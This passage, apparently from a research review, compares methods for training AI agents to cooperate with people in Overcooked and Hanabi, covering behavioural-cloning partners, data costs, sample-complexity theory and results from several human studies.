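The clones' low test scores are direct evidence that their behaviour breaks down outside the recorded situations. They failed most tests of things a person would be expected to do, such as picking up a finished soup from a counter. Yet their average score with a range of simulated partners was only slightly below that of the fitted rule-based model, at 71.8 against 77.7.

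None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Errors in the clone don't account for all of these failures. Even with a perfect human model, an agent that has found one good way to score has little incentive to explore other situations, and Knott and colleagues saw agents fail because irrelevant dishes were on the counters. When the researchers started practice games from situations in the human recordings, the agents passed more tests in nearly every category. The average score with simulated partners stayed the same for agents trained with clones but fell for those trained with rule-based models.

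The researchers also replaced the single training clone with 20 that learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random starting weights. Agents trained with all 20 did better on every kind of test and had a higher average score than agents trained with one, even though that one was the best of the 20.

Training the agent with 20 clones instead of one is an improvement that needs no new recordings. It probably works because the clones agree where there is plenty of data and disagree where there is little. An agent that exploits one clone's odd reaction at the dish dispenser will do badly with the other 19. Mistakes that all the clones share, such as those caused by a sample that favours the wrong side of the passage, would remain.

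Training with 20 rule-based models instead of one had no effect or made the agents worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that these models differed so much that the agent could not learn to play with all of them. But larger groups of up to 500 rule-based models produced slightly better agents, which does not fit this explanation well. The researchers consider their conclusions about specific training methods preliminary. The tests also do not measure how often people would create the tested situations in a real game.

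### Recording people with the current agent

If the clone fails in situations that the agent creates, the obvious remedy is to record people in those situations. Carroll and colleagues proposed doing this repeatedly:

```
data ← games between people
repeat:
    clone ← behavioural cloning on data
    agent ← reinforcement learning with clone as partner
    data  ← data + new games between people and agent
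```

If the agent has learned to block the dish dispenser, the next round of recordings will include people who have been blocked. The clone then learns how people actually respond, and blocking stops working in training.

This is a version of dataset aggregation, which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced for imitators in 2011. They showed that with this method, an imitator's loss can grow in proportion to T instead of T², as long as the imitator can recover from individual mistakes. The guarantee does not directly apply to behavioural cloning play, because each new agent may find new errors to exploit. People may also change how they play as they get used to the agent, which makes earlier recordings less relevant. Each round requires new participants. Carroll's team did not test the procedure.

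### Hedging against a wrong model

Poker researchers met a similar problem when they tried to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. A best response to an estimated opponent wins a lot if the estimate is right, but can lose heavily if it is wrong. Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a compromise. They calculate a strategy for a modified game in which the opponent follows the estimated policy ρ̂ with probability p and otherwise plays as damagingly as possible:

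max_π [ p · J(π, ρ̂) + (1 − p) · min_ρ J(π, ρ) ]

When p = 1, this is an ordinary best response, and when p = 0, it is the safest strategy against any opponent. In two-player Texas Hold'em, intermediate values of p produced strategies that still exploited the expected weakness but were much harder to beat than best responses.

Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, then let p depend on the amount of data at each decision, so the strategy relies on the model where they had often observed the opponent and plays more safely elsewhere. This worked well even with very few observations.

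The formula does not transfer directly to a cooperative game, because the worst possible partner is too destructive. As Knott and colleagues point out, it could stand in front of the serving area and prevent any soup from being delivered. All agents would then score zero, and the second term would give no guidance. A designer can replace the worst partner with an average over plausible simulated ones, ρ₁ to ρ_K:

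max_π [ p · J(π, ρ_C) + (1 − p) · (1/K) Σ_k J(π, ρ_k) ]

Knott's team tried something close to this, with p at one half, by training an agent with ten clones and ten rule-based models. It did about as well on the tests as an agent trained with 20 clones. Its average score with simulated partners was higher, but the gain came entirely from one layout and half of those partners were themselves rule-based models, so the benefit of mixing the two is uncertain. This version also uses the same p everywhere, while the 2009 poker method relies on the model only where data supports it. The optimal behaviour prior is closer to the poker method, because a clone that starts as a self-play agent tends to fall back on competent play where recordings are scarce.

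### A distribution over human policies

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, derive their human model from the game's reward instead of fitting a clone to recordings of people. This avoids the clone's sampling errors, but the designer has to know what people are trying to achieve.

The standard model of this kind, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a person follows a sequence of actions τ with probability proportional to exp(β · return of τ), where β sets how strongly people prefer better sequences. Under this model, bad choices are rare and independent of each other. Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the problem with a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. The model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because the four earlier choices don't affect its prediction.

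Their alternative applies the same formula to whole policies:

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

The model now assumes that each person keeps to one policy, so each observed action is evidence about the next. If someone has taken the longer route for four days, the model predicts that they will take it again. In the passage example, it could start by treating both sides as about equally likely, then strongly favour one side after a person has passed a few times. This doesn't require knowing how many people in the population prefer the left.

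The set of all policies is too large to calculate this directly. As in GAMMA, the researchers train a network in which each value of a random vector z produces a different way of playing. However, they train it without recorded games, rewarding its policies for scoring well and for differing from one another. To predict a person's actions, they generate thousands of games with randomly drawn policies and train a second network to predict each next action from everything the player has done so far.

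They tested these predictions on the 2019 recordings of real players in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. After watching a player for less than three minutes, the model predicted that player's actions almost as well as a clone fitted to other recordings. A self-play agent and the standard Boltzmann model did no better than guessing. This is good evidence that people's departures from ideal play in Overcooked are consistent enough to be learned during a game.

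The evidence about cooperation is weaker. The researchers trained agents with partners drawn from the distribution and tested them with a held-out clone, not with people. These agents did better than those trained with the standard Boltzmann model. They nearly matched the BCP agent without human data but did not outperform it, even though their partner model was meant to avoid BCP's errors.

Giving the agent a memory made little difference, even though the distribution was used mainly so that the agent could adapt to its partner. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train. The test may also have given the agent little to adapt to, because each layout had only one test clone, which did not vary between games as different people would.

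The approach removes the error that comes from relying on a small sample, but it introduces error when people are not fairly close to optimal for the reward the designer specified. The model could assign an extremely low probability to the actions of someone who wants something else, such as the cook who avoids onions.

### Richer imitation

Another option is to keep the recordings and build a better imitator. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) presents MIMIC, a method that uses short descriptions of behaviour to distinguish ways of playing. A model that can interpret images and text takes eight recordings at a time and describes what is distinctive about each. The imitator then learns to predict actions from the situation and a numerical version of the description.

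During play, another network produces a new description at regular intervals, based on recent images of the game. This gives the imitator a form of memory and lets it keep to one style for a while. A designer can also steer the imitator without new recordings by typing in a description, such as one of a cautious player.

In Overcooked, the researchers paired each imitator with a held-out clone for 100 games. The table also shows how much each imitator's overall mix of actions differed from the human players'. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

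| Layout | Score, ordinary cloning | Score, MIMIC | Distance from human actions, ordinary cloning | Distance from human actions, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 115.8 | 151.8 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Coordination Ring | 113.0 | 121.0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 215.8 | 227.6 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

MIMIC scored higher on all three layouts, but resembling people matters more for a training partner than scoring well. By the researchers' measure, MIMIC matched people more closely on only one layout. That measure, a distance based on how often each action occurs, is crude because it ignores when the actions occur. A variant that also received a description of the other cook's behaviour reduced the distance to 0.03 on Coordination Ring.

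Trivedi and colleagues argue that MIMIC could serve directly as a partner for training new agents, but they did not train any with it, and no people took part. They demonstrated steering only on robot tasks such as aligning and sorting boxes. Steering might let a designer add rare kinds of player to the training set, but the designer would still need to check that real players of that kind behave as the imitator does.

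### Learning from the recordings without a clone

Researchers can also train an agent without a clone. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) trains an agent directly on recordings of people playing together. The agent never plays in a simulator. It uses what happened next in the recordings to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s.

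An ordinary algorithm would be open to the same kind of exploitation, because it would overestimate some actions that nobody had tried and then choose them. Hong and colleagues use conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are not in the data. The agent therefore stays closer to what people have done, but can still combine parts of different games.

For example, a player in one game might change plans and leave a plate on the counter, and a player in another might pick up a nearby plate and serve the soup. The agent can infer that leaving a plate near its partner may lead the partner to serve, even if no recorded pair did this on purpose.

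Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people in versions of Overcooked that gave double points for certain soups, such as those the human delivered. They recorded 30 games for each method and layout. The agent scored higher than two forms of imitation and an FCP agent. In one game, it put a plate down near its partner, who dropped an onion to serve the soup. The researchers checked that this strategy did not appear in the training data.

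A second version of the agent estimates the partner's current strategy from recent play and updates the estimate as that strategy changes. This addresses a memoryless clone's inability to adapt. When soups made only with tomatoes were worth double, the agent blocked the way to the onions until its partner switched to tomatoes, then went back to work. With human partners, it scored well above both imitation and the simpler version. With a scripted partner that always chose onions, all the methods scored about the same, which suggests that the advantage came from changing what people did.

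Hong and colleagues also report that teams scored more in the last 100 timesteps than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence of influence, because every game starts with empty pots, so no pair can deliver soup straight away.

Among the remedies, only these results show an agent learning to use people's ability to adapt, and the researchers tested the agent with real players. But the study had only ten participants and did not include an agent trained with a clone, so it is unclear whether learning directly from recordings works better than behavioural cloning play with the same data. Hong and colleagues also warn that an agent with the wrong objective could steer people towards worse decisions.

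## How much human data is needed, and what it costs

More recordings of human play would correct many of a clone's errors, so the dispute over human data is partly about cost. Strouse and colleagues call collecting "large amounts of human data" an "onerous and expensive" step, and present avoiding it as one of the main advantages of fictitious co-play (FCP). They don't say how much it costs, but their appendix gives enough detail to estimate it.

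### What the Overcooked studies recorded

The two main studies count their data differently, so the table puts them in the same units. Because both cooks act at every timestep, a game of 1,200 timesteps gives a clone 2,400 examples to learn from.

| Per layout | 2019 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded games | 12 to 17 | 5 |
| Timesteps, counted once for the pair | about 18,000 | 6,000 |
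| Actions, counting both players | about 36,000 | 12,000 |
| Actions available to each clone | about 18,000 | 6,000 |

For their version of behavioural cloning play (BCP), Strouse and colleagues trained clones on 6,000 timesteps per layout, a third of the 18,000 that Carroll and colleagues report. They give their own figure as 12,000 steps and attribute the smaller amount to "data collection limitations", but the 12,000 counts both players' actions, while the 18,000 counts each timestep once. They collected five games of 1,200 timesteps on each of five layouts, which makes 30,000 timesteps, and they report the total as 60,000.

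The training settings also suggest that the 2021 baseline had a third as much data per layout as the 2019 clones, not two thirds. The training clone took 32,000 learning steps of 256 examples each and went through its data 273 times, so it had about 32,000 × 256 / 273 ≈ 30,000 examples, or 6,000 per layout. The held-out clone's settings give the same number. Each 2019 clone had about 18,000 examples per layout.

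It is unclear how much this hurt BCP. Strouse and colleagues report that their clones scored about as well as the 2019 ones, doing better on the same three layouts and worse on the same two. But a clone can score well without playing like a person, and the researchers chose when to stop training each clone based on how well it scored when paired with a copy of itself.

The smaller sample probably did more harm to the range of behaviour the clone saw. Five games give ten single-player recordings, or five per clone, compared with about 16 in 2019. Suppose 30% of people always pass on the left and the rest always pass on the right. In a sample of five people, the majority will pass on the left 16% of the time. With 16 people, this happens about 5% of the time, counting half of the ties as left majorities. FCP's win over BCP in 2021 is therefore weaker evidence against human data than the paper's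 comparison suggests.

### What the recordings cost

Strouse and colleagues do not report what they paid the people they recorded, but their other figures allow an estimate. Their games with people ran at five timesteps per second. At that speed, a game of 1,200 timesteps lasts four minutes, and 25 two-player games take 200 person-minutes. Participants in their user study earned an average of $10.74 for 31.2 minutes, or about 34 cents a minute. At that rate, the recordings would cost about $70.

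This figure is slightly too low, because participants played with a partner for only 20 of the 31 minutes and spent the rest on instructions, practice and questions. Ten people playing for 20 minutes each would supply the 200 minutes, and ten full sessions would cost $107.

Paying the 114 people who tested the agents cost about $1,220. The recordings for BCP would add 6% to 9% to that. Matching the 2019 amount of data for the baseline would have cost another $140 to $215 in pay, so pay is unlikely to have been the limitation the researchers had in mind.

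FCP needs a pool of partners instead of human recordings. The 32 self-play agents trained for a billion timesteps each. At five timesteps per second, that is about 200 years of play in total, compared with 100 minutes of recorded human games. Each agent used one graphics processor (GPU) for at least three days, or at least 96 GPU-days for the pool. At an assumed rental price of $1 per GPU-hour, the pool would cost at least $2,300. Both methods also have the cost of training the final agent.

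By these estimates, human data cost less than simulation in 2021. Simulation has since become much faster. The program used in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* runs about 30,000 timesteps per second on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, 32 billion timesteps would take 12 days on a single GPU. The comparison is rough because the game's implementation and the agents' networks differ. The price of people's time has not fallen in the same way. The study paid its 73 participants $11 each for a median of 34 minutes, which is close to the 2021 rate.

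The same study also avoided the cost of recording new players by training its human models on the games that Carroll's team had published. It lists 86 games over the five layouts, ten more than the 2019 paper counted as usable. A dataset that costs a few hundred dollars is inexpensive if many later studies can use it, provided they use the same kitchens.

### What the sum leaves out

Players' pay is probably a small part of the cost of collecting human data. Two people recorded together must be online at the same time. One may have to wait for the other, and if either leaves the game early, neither can finish it. Testing an agent is simpler because the agent is always available.

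Some games will also be unusable. Carroll and colleagues do not say how many of their recordings they discarded, but they removed 41 of the 300 later games with agents. At that rate, a researcher would have to record 29 games to keep 25. The four extra games would add little to the pay, but someone would have to inspect the recordings.

Building a website where people can play, writing instructions and obtaining ethical approval could easily cost more than paying the players. But anyone who tests an agent with people has to do most of this anyway. Strouse and colleagues' study, for example, went through ethics review and had a tutorial and a practice game. BCP mainly adds the software for matching two people, the recording sessions and the work of fitting a clone.

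Strouse and colleagues also mention possible privacy concerns. Recordings of people driving or working at home could reveal a great deal about them, unlike recordings of Overcooked games. A clone fitted to a handful of people might also reproduce one person's habits closely enough to identify that person. Cost estimates based on hourly pay leave out these risks, which could rule out recording altogether in some settings.

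### Why the cost grows

The Overcooked clones needed few recordings partly because researchers had picked out useful information for them. Strouse and colleagues trained their agents on images of 56 by 56 pixels in three colours, or 9,408 numbers. They expected a clone to need a lot of human data to learn from such images, so they gave it a short description of the kitchen instead, which included the state of each pot and the distance to the nearest dish.

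A simple calculation shows how much this saves. Suppose a researcher tried to estimate what people do in each situation separately, by counting. With six possible actions and n observations of one situation, the expected total variation distance between the estimate and people's true behaviour is at most

½ · √(5 / n)

Reducing the error to 0.01, the value used earlier to keep the loss to a tenth of the score, could take 12,500 observations of that one situation, while reducing it to 0.1 could take 125. Each 2019 clone had about 18,000 examples for a whole kitchen, so it could work only by treating many situations as alike. The designer decides which situations count as alike by choosing the features. That is fairly easy in a kitchen with onions and pots, but nobody could list the right features for a household robot that has to work in any home.

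Knowledge of the rules can also take the place of data. Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so swapping red and blue throughout a recorded game gives another valid game. The colours can be arranged in 120 ways. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, shuffled them at random while training their clones. This gives a clone more examples, but all from the same players.

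The cost also grows in proportion to the number of tasks, because the 2019 method needs new recordings for each kitchen. Collecting the 2021 amount of data for 100 kitchens would cost $1,400 to $2,100 in pay, at $14 to $21 per layout. A program can generate too many kitchens for people to record play in each one, so the clone then has to generalise across kitchens, as in the optimal behaviour prior.

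New groups of people pose the same problem. The two-player Hanabi games that Dizdarević and colleagues released come from committed players who follow a shared system of conventions. The average score is 23.4 out of 25, and the lowest is 13. A clone fitted to these games would be a poor model of a family playing for the first time, and more games from the same players would not fix that.

Correcting a clone's errors requires fresh recordings of people playing with the current agent. Only one person plays in each of these games, so matching the 2021 total of 60,000 human actions would take 50 four-minute games. Paying the participants would again cost about $70 to $107 per round. The delay may be a greater burden, because the agent has to finish training before each round, and researchers who want to know how strangers behave have to recruit new participants.

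A user study already produces recordings of this kind. The 114 participants in the 2021 study each played 20 games of 300 timesteps, for a total of 684,000 human actions, more than 11 times as many as in the clones' recordings. Because they played with several different agents, the recordings would have shown how people respond to unfamiliar partners. A team that plans to test its agent repeatedly could train the next clone on recordings from the last test at little extra cost, as long as it tests the new agent with different people.

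### How many samples theory requires

In the counting example, people respond only to the current situation. If they also respond to what their partner did earlier, each history of play is a separate situation, and the amount of data needed grows much faster.

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, analyse this problem in a simple setting. Two players repeat the same small game for T rounds. In each round, each player chooses one of N actions and receives a payoff that depends on both choices and on the player's own type, which the partner doesn't know. The agent receives recordings of members of a population playing with each other, including their types, and then has to cooperate with a new member.

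After t rounds, N²ᵗ histories are possible. With two actions and ten rounds, a player may have to make decisions after any of

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹ = 349,525

different histories. An agent that can only imitate needs examples of all those that matter, so the number of recordings it needs grows exponentially with the length of the game.

An agent that waits until play to learn about its partner still faces the difficulty. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves that no algorithm can guarantee cooperation with an arbitrary partner in a repeated game, even if the partner always forgives mistakes. Any guarantee must therefore assume something about how partners behave.

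Loftin and colleagues assume that each member of the population is consistent and that members are compatible with each other. A member is consistent if, over the whole game, it does almost as well as it would have done by always playing the single best action against its partner's moves. Members are compatible if, when two of them play together, they very probably do about as well as they would in some equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for both.

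These assumptions are not enough without recordings. Imagine a population whose members open with a sequence of moves that tells their partner what type they are. If the partner's reply doesn't match a sequence they know, they switch to a cautious strategy for the rest of the game. Members cooperate well with each other, but an outsider cannot guess the right sequence.

This is a formal argument for collecting data from the people an agent will play with, because a varied set of simulated partners might never include their handshake. But it describes a worst case. Someone playing Overcooked with a stranger is unlikely to stop cooperating just because the stranger's first few moves were unusual.

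Recordings alone are not enough either. If the members of a population are consistent but not compatible, they may all be players who settle on poor outcomes with each other. An agent then cannot learn to cooperate well with them, even from infinitely many recordings.

When both assumptions hold, the agent needs far fewer recordings than pure imitation would. It imitates a member of the population only until it and its partner have found a good way to play together. It then commits to a strategy that leaves the partner worse off for departing from that way of playing, unless the partner has found something better for itself. If three rounds of imitation were enough in the example above, the agent would have to cover only 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories instead of 349,525.

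The Overcooked clones avoid the exponential growth more crudely, by ignoring history, so they need less data but can't represent people who adapt. A possible compromise suggested by the theory is to use scarce recordings for the opening of a game, when partners are working out how to divide the work. But the theory's guarantee holds only if people are consistent in the technical sense. It also covers only repeated games in which nothing carries over between rounds except the players' memories, so it can't be used to work out how many games to record in an Overcooked kitchen, where pots fill up and counters get crowded.

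### What a thousand games of Hanabi are worth

Recordings can be free if people already play a game online. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), for example, studies human Hanabi conventions using public logs from the website hanab.live. Such logs still need filtering. The researchers removed unfinished games and games involving bots, which left 425 games by 155 players. Only 95 different pairs played these games, so the researchers treated the pair as the unit when estimating uncertainty.

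Dizdarević and colleagues used the same website to test how useful a small dataset is. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games, and released 1,858 and 1,221 of them, respectively. Each released set has 1,000 games for training and the rest for checking the results. The researchers used the large collection to build human-like test partners, first by cloning and then by self-play with a penalty for departing from the clone. Anyone may enter an agent, which then plays 1,000 games with these partners.

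Paying people for even the small dataset would be expensive. A two-player game lasts about 65 moves. At an assumed 20 seconds per move and the 2021 rate of pay, 1,000 games would cost about $15,000, and 100,000 would cost $1.5 million. The players would also have to know the conventions already.

The table shows average scores out of 25 with the test partners.

| Agent | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
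|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.0 | not tested |
| FCP | none | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Self-play | none | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model | none | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given a description of the conventions | none | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Clone used as the agent | 1,000 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Clone improved by regularised self-play | 1,000 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| BCP | 1,000 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
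| BCP | full dataset | 22.6 | 18.8 |

With two players, 1,000 games were enough for BCP to beat FCP by more than five points, even though FCP's pool had 144 partners (four checkpoints from each of 36 training runs). This result supports the earlier suspicion of Strouse's team that a population large enough for Overcooked might be too small for games with more conventions. But the researchers trained only one FCP agent, so its score may partly reflect an unlucky run.

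Off-belief learning used no human data and did better than both. In its basic form, this method trains an agent to use only the literal information a hint gives about the cards, ignoring any further meaning from convention. The test agent was trained by repeating the procedure over four levels, each building on the one before. Its success shows that training without human data can work without a varied population, and suggests that much of good Hanabi play can be worked out from the rules.

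With the full dataset, BCP overtook off-belief learning by 1.6 points. Increasing the data from 1,000 games to about 100,000 raised the two-player clone's accuracy in predicting human moves from 46% to 67% and the BCP agent's score by 3.2 points. With three players, about 46 times as much data raised the clone's accuracy from 40% to 51% and the agent's score by 6.9 points. The first thousand games therefore helped much more per game than the rest, at least with two players, but the additional games still brought large gains.

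The test favours BCP over off-belief learning, because BCP's training clones and the test partners learned from games by the same community, and in the full-data version from the same dataset. Off-belief learning still scored higher than BCP trained with 1,000 games, which is good evidence that a small human dataset is not always the best starting point. The test may overstate BCP's lead with the full dataset.

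The clone is a useful training partner despite its surprisingly low score. A clone fitted to 1,000 two-player games lost all its lives in at least half of its test games, which counts as zero points, yet the BCP agent trained with it averaged 19.4. This may be because the clone follows human conventions well enough in common situations, and a better player keeps the game from reaching the situations where the clone fails.

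A third player makes cloning harder. Even when trained on the full dataset, clones playing with their own copies scored zero in 71% of three-player games, compared with about 15% of two-player games. The three-player clones had less than half as many games to learn from, but the size of the gap suggests that data needs grow quickly with the number of players. With 1,000 games, BCP's lead over FCP almost disappeared, and regularised self-play did better than either.

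Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't make effective use of small human datasets. This seems too strong for two-player BCP, which scored nine points more than self-play. The conclusion better fits regularised self-play, the combined method in the table, which scored well below BCP in the two-player game.

The DeepSeek-R1 results suggest that written conventions may be a cheaper source of human knowledge. Adding a description of the Hanabi community's written conventions to the model's instructions raised its two-player score by 4.5 points without any recorded games, but raised its three-player score by only 0.2. The researchers ran just 100 games with this model, which dates from January 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current language models could do with the same description.

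## How the agents do with new people, and whether a clone can stand in for them

Dizdarević and colleagues scored their Hanabi agents with partners built from recordings of human play instead of with people. Much of the work on Overcooked does the same. This saves time and money, but a score with a clone is only useful if it indicates how well the agent would do with someone it has never met. Whether it does depends on the quality of the clone and on who the new person is.

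### What makes a person new

The easiest case for the agents is playing with someone who resembles the recorded players, in the same kitchen. Carroll's team tested this in 2019, recruiting both the recorded players and the test players through Mechanical Turk and using the same five layouts for both. The 2021 study also put new people in familiar kitchens. In 2024, Liang and colleagues recruited their test players through Prolific, but their human data for Counter Circuit came from the 2019 recordings, so the two groups may have differed more than in Carroll's study.

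New people may also have different skills or habits. About half of Liang's participants described themselves as Overcooked novices, and 18% were new to video games. The published scores pool novices with experienced players, so we can't tell from them whether training with human data helps more with one group than the other.

People also change during a test. Liang's participants scored higher as they played more rounds, but the agents appeared in random order, which spread this improvement across the methods. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) presents software for running such experiments in a browser. It reports that over repeated games with an AI partner, people delivered a growing share of the dishes themselves. These human-AI pairs performed about the same throughout, whereas pairs of people improved with practice.

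The kitchen can be new as well as the person. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) generated 6,000 kitchens and trained the agent most on the combinations of kitchen and partner in which it scored worst. When paired with a simulated human or real people in kitchens it had not trained in, the agent scored higher than agents trained with three other ways of choosing kitchens. The simulated human was the rule-based one from Yang and colleagues, which plans its own path and so doesn't need recordings from each kitchen.

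### The human studies side by side

The table compares the 2019, 2021 and 2024 studies, which tested behavioural cloning play (BCP) with people, and a 2026 study that did not. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, the 2026 study by Zhang, Liang and colleagues, introduced cross-environment co-play (CECP).

| Study | People | Who played with whom | Length of a game | Layouts | Compared with BCP | Result for BCP |
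|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, 2019 | 60 | Each person with one type of agent | 400 timesteps | Five standard layouts | Self-play, population-based training | Ahead of both overall |
| Strouse and colleagues, 2021 | 114 | Each person with several types | 300 timesteps (one minute) | Five standard layouts | Fictitious co-play (FCP), population play, self-play | Behind FCP, level with population play, ahead of self-play |
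| Liang and colleagues, 2024 | 80 | Each person with several types | One minute | Counter Circuit, Multi-strategy Counter | FCP, CoMeDi, maximum entropy population (MEP), generative models | Ahead of FCP on both layouts; behind MEP on the first, ahead on the second |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 73 | Each person with six types | 200 timesteps | Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring | No BCP agent | Not tested |

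Only the direction of the results is comparable across studies, because the scores depend heavily on the set-up. MEP, for example, averaged 76 points with people on Counter Circuit in Liang's study and about 134 in a 2023 study that ran the game differently.

The 2019 and 2021 studies mainly tested new people in familiar kitchens. Liang's study did the same but added a kitchen with more ways to play. Zhang's study tested new people and new kitchens together, but only for the agents trained on generated kitchens, since the other agents had trained on the test layouts. People could adapt in all four studies, but none measured how much a particular agent benefited from this, which would require several games in a row with the same agent.

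### Why human data lost in 2021 and did well in 2024

In 2021, FCP roughly matched or beat BCP on every layout. Liang's team later found human data especially useful on their new, more complex layout, Multi-strategy Counter. The added complexity can't fully explain why BCP did better this time, because it also beat FCP on Counter Circuit, which both studies used.

BCP had more data in 2024. On Counter Circuit, half of the 2019 recordings contain three times as many human actions as each of Strouse's clones learned from. The extra data probably helped, but neither team varied the amount of human data and tested the resulting agents with people.

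The amount of data is a less convincing explanation for the difference between Liang's own two layouts. BCP did better on the new layout, Multi-strategy Counter, where the recordings cover about 15,200 timesteps, than on Counter Circuit, where they cover about 18,000. However, the new layout had 38 recorded games and Counter Circuit had 15, so the new layout's clone may have learned from more people. Another appendix in the paper gives different counts, with 37 training recordings for Counter Circuit and 11 for the new layout, possibly because someone swapped the two layouts' numbers.

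Another possible explanation is that a single clone represents people less well than partners with a range of styles. Liang's study isolated this factor by training one agent with an ordinary clone and another with a generative model that produces varied styles, fitted to human games from the same dataset. The agent trained with the generative model scored about a tenth higher on Counter Circuit (p = .01) and about a tenth lower on Multi-strategy Counter, though the second difference could be due to chance (p = .07). Knott's team also found that 20 clones made better training partners than one, but tested this only in simulation.

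The networks and observations differed too. Strouse's team trained each agent on images of all five layouts. Liang's team built on software that gives the agent a description of the kitchen's features and trains a separate agent for each layout. Each study used the same type of network for all the agents it compared, but one format may still suit some methods better than others, and neither study tested this.

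Such implementation details can matter more than the choice of method. Yu, Gao and colleagues, who wrote that software for *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, retrained several existing methods and tested them with the published 2019 clones. On Counter Circuit, their version of FCP scored between 93 and 96 points, while the best result in earlier papers was about 55.

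In Liang's settings, the agents trained with human data also practised for 150 million timesteps, compared with 100 million for those trained with simulated partners. The paper doesn't test whether the extra practice mattered.

FCP's weakness in the 2024 study probably explains much of the result on Counter Circuit. An agent trained with a generative model of the same FCP population scored more than twice as much as FCP there, and slightly more than BCP, so the population evidently contained enough useful behaviour to train a better agent. Having only 24 partners in the pool may also have held FCP back. Yu's team found that doubling a pool of 36 partners made no clear difference, but did not report results for smaller pools.

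The evidence for human data is stronger on Multi-strategy Counter, where BCP beat the best agent trained directly with a simulated population by 21 points. But this is only one new layout, so we can't tell whether the lead comes from the layout's complexity, the new recordings or something else.

### The range of human play

Researchers test with clones because a clone is always available and can play thousands of games with every agent. A clone doesn't improve with practice as people do, which makes agents simpler to compare but leaves the effect of that learning out of the test.

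Yu and colleagues checked whether the 2019 clones cover the range of human play. For each game, they calculated a player's share of the onions put into pots and of the soups delivered. A player who did all the cooking and none of the serving would score 1 and 0. On Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the clones' games covered only a narrow part of the range found in human games.

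Some narrowing is inevitable, because a single clone averages over many players. It can't specialise in cooking in one game and serving in the next unless the situation leads it to. The comparison is also limited, because it is a scatter plot without a measure of overlap, and the two shares don't describe the players' routes or timing. But it suggests that an agent can score well with the clone without having to cope with some of the ways people divide the work.

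#### Partners with hidden preferences

Yu's team wanted to add this missing variety without using human data. Their method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), assumes that a person may care about something other than the official score. It gives each simulated partner its own hidden reward:

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

Each φ records whether an event has just happened, such as someone picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and each w sets how much that event raises or lowers the partner's hidden reward. The partner learns to maximise this reward while a second agent, training alongside it, maximises the official score. A partner with a negative weight for deliveries, for example, might learn to cook and leave the serving to others.

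The researchers trained 36 such partners with random weights and kept 18 whose behaviour differed widely. They added 18 partners from an MEP population, which play only for the official score, and trained the final agent with both sets of 18.

They also proved that any fixed way of playing can be explained by some hidden reward. Once the other player's policy is fixed, the partner faces a one-player game. If the partner also receives a small bonus for acting unpredictably, one can derive from its action probabilities a reward that makes them optimal. The proof doesn't cover people who adapt. It also allows any reward, whereas the training used a weighted sum of a few events.

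The designer has to choose those events and their possible weights. In the kitchens with tomatoes, the weight for picking up a tomato was 0, 10 or 20, while the weight for picking up an onion was −5, 0 or 5. The random search was therefore more likely to produce partners who strongly liked tomatoes than partners who strongly liked onions. This is useful if the designer expects such people, but the search doesn't find their preference without the designer's help.

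#### Results with people

Yu's team tested HSP, FCP, MEP and another population method with 60 volunteers, 12 on each of five layouts. More than 90% had never played Overcooked. The volunteers first played with all four agents for as long as they liked and ranked them. They then played 24 games, trying to score as much as possible. By then they knew the agents, so the scored games did not test how well people and agents cooperate when they first play together.

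After the free games, people preferred HSP on every layout except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher. In Distant Tomato, a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make but some people choose tomatoes, HSP was the only agent that added tomatoes to a pot already partly filled with them. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots, HSP averaged 383 points, and no other agent averaged more than 324.

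On the standard layouts, the agents' scores with clones can be compared directly with their scores with people. On Counter Circuit, HSP scored 107 with the clones and MEP scored 109 or 111, depending on the starting position. With people, HSP averaged about 155 and MEP about 134, a difference of one soup per game. On Asymmetric Advantages, HSP led by 9 to 14 points with the clones, but with people the agents scored about the same as each other. The researchers suggest that all the agents had reached the highest possible score there.

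HSP may have done better than the other agents with people on Counter Circuit because it passed onions over the middle counter more often. Passing works only if the partner joins in, so testing with a clone that rarely joined in would hide this advantage.

The two tests differed in the agents' speed as well as their partners, so some of the difference in results may be due to speed. In the games with people, the researchers made each agent wait seven timesteps before every move, because participants in earlier trials had felt uncomfortable with faster agents and contributed little to the score. The study also had no BCP agent, so it can't show whether hidden preferences are a better source of variety than recordings.

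### A test partner that stands still

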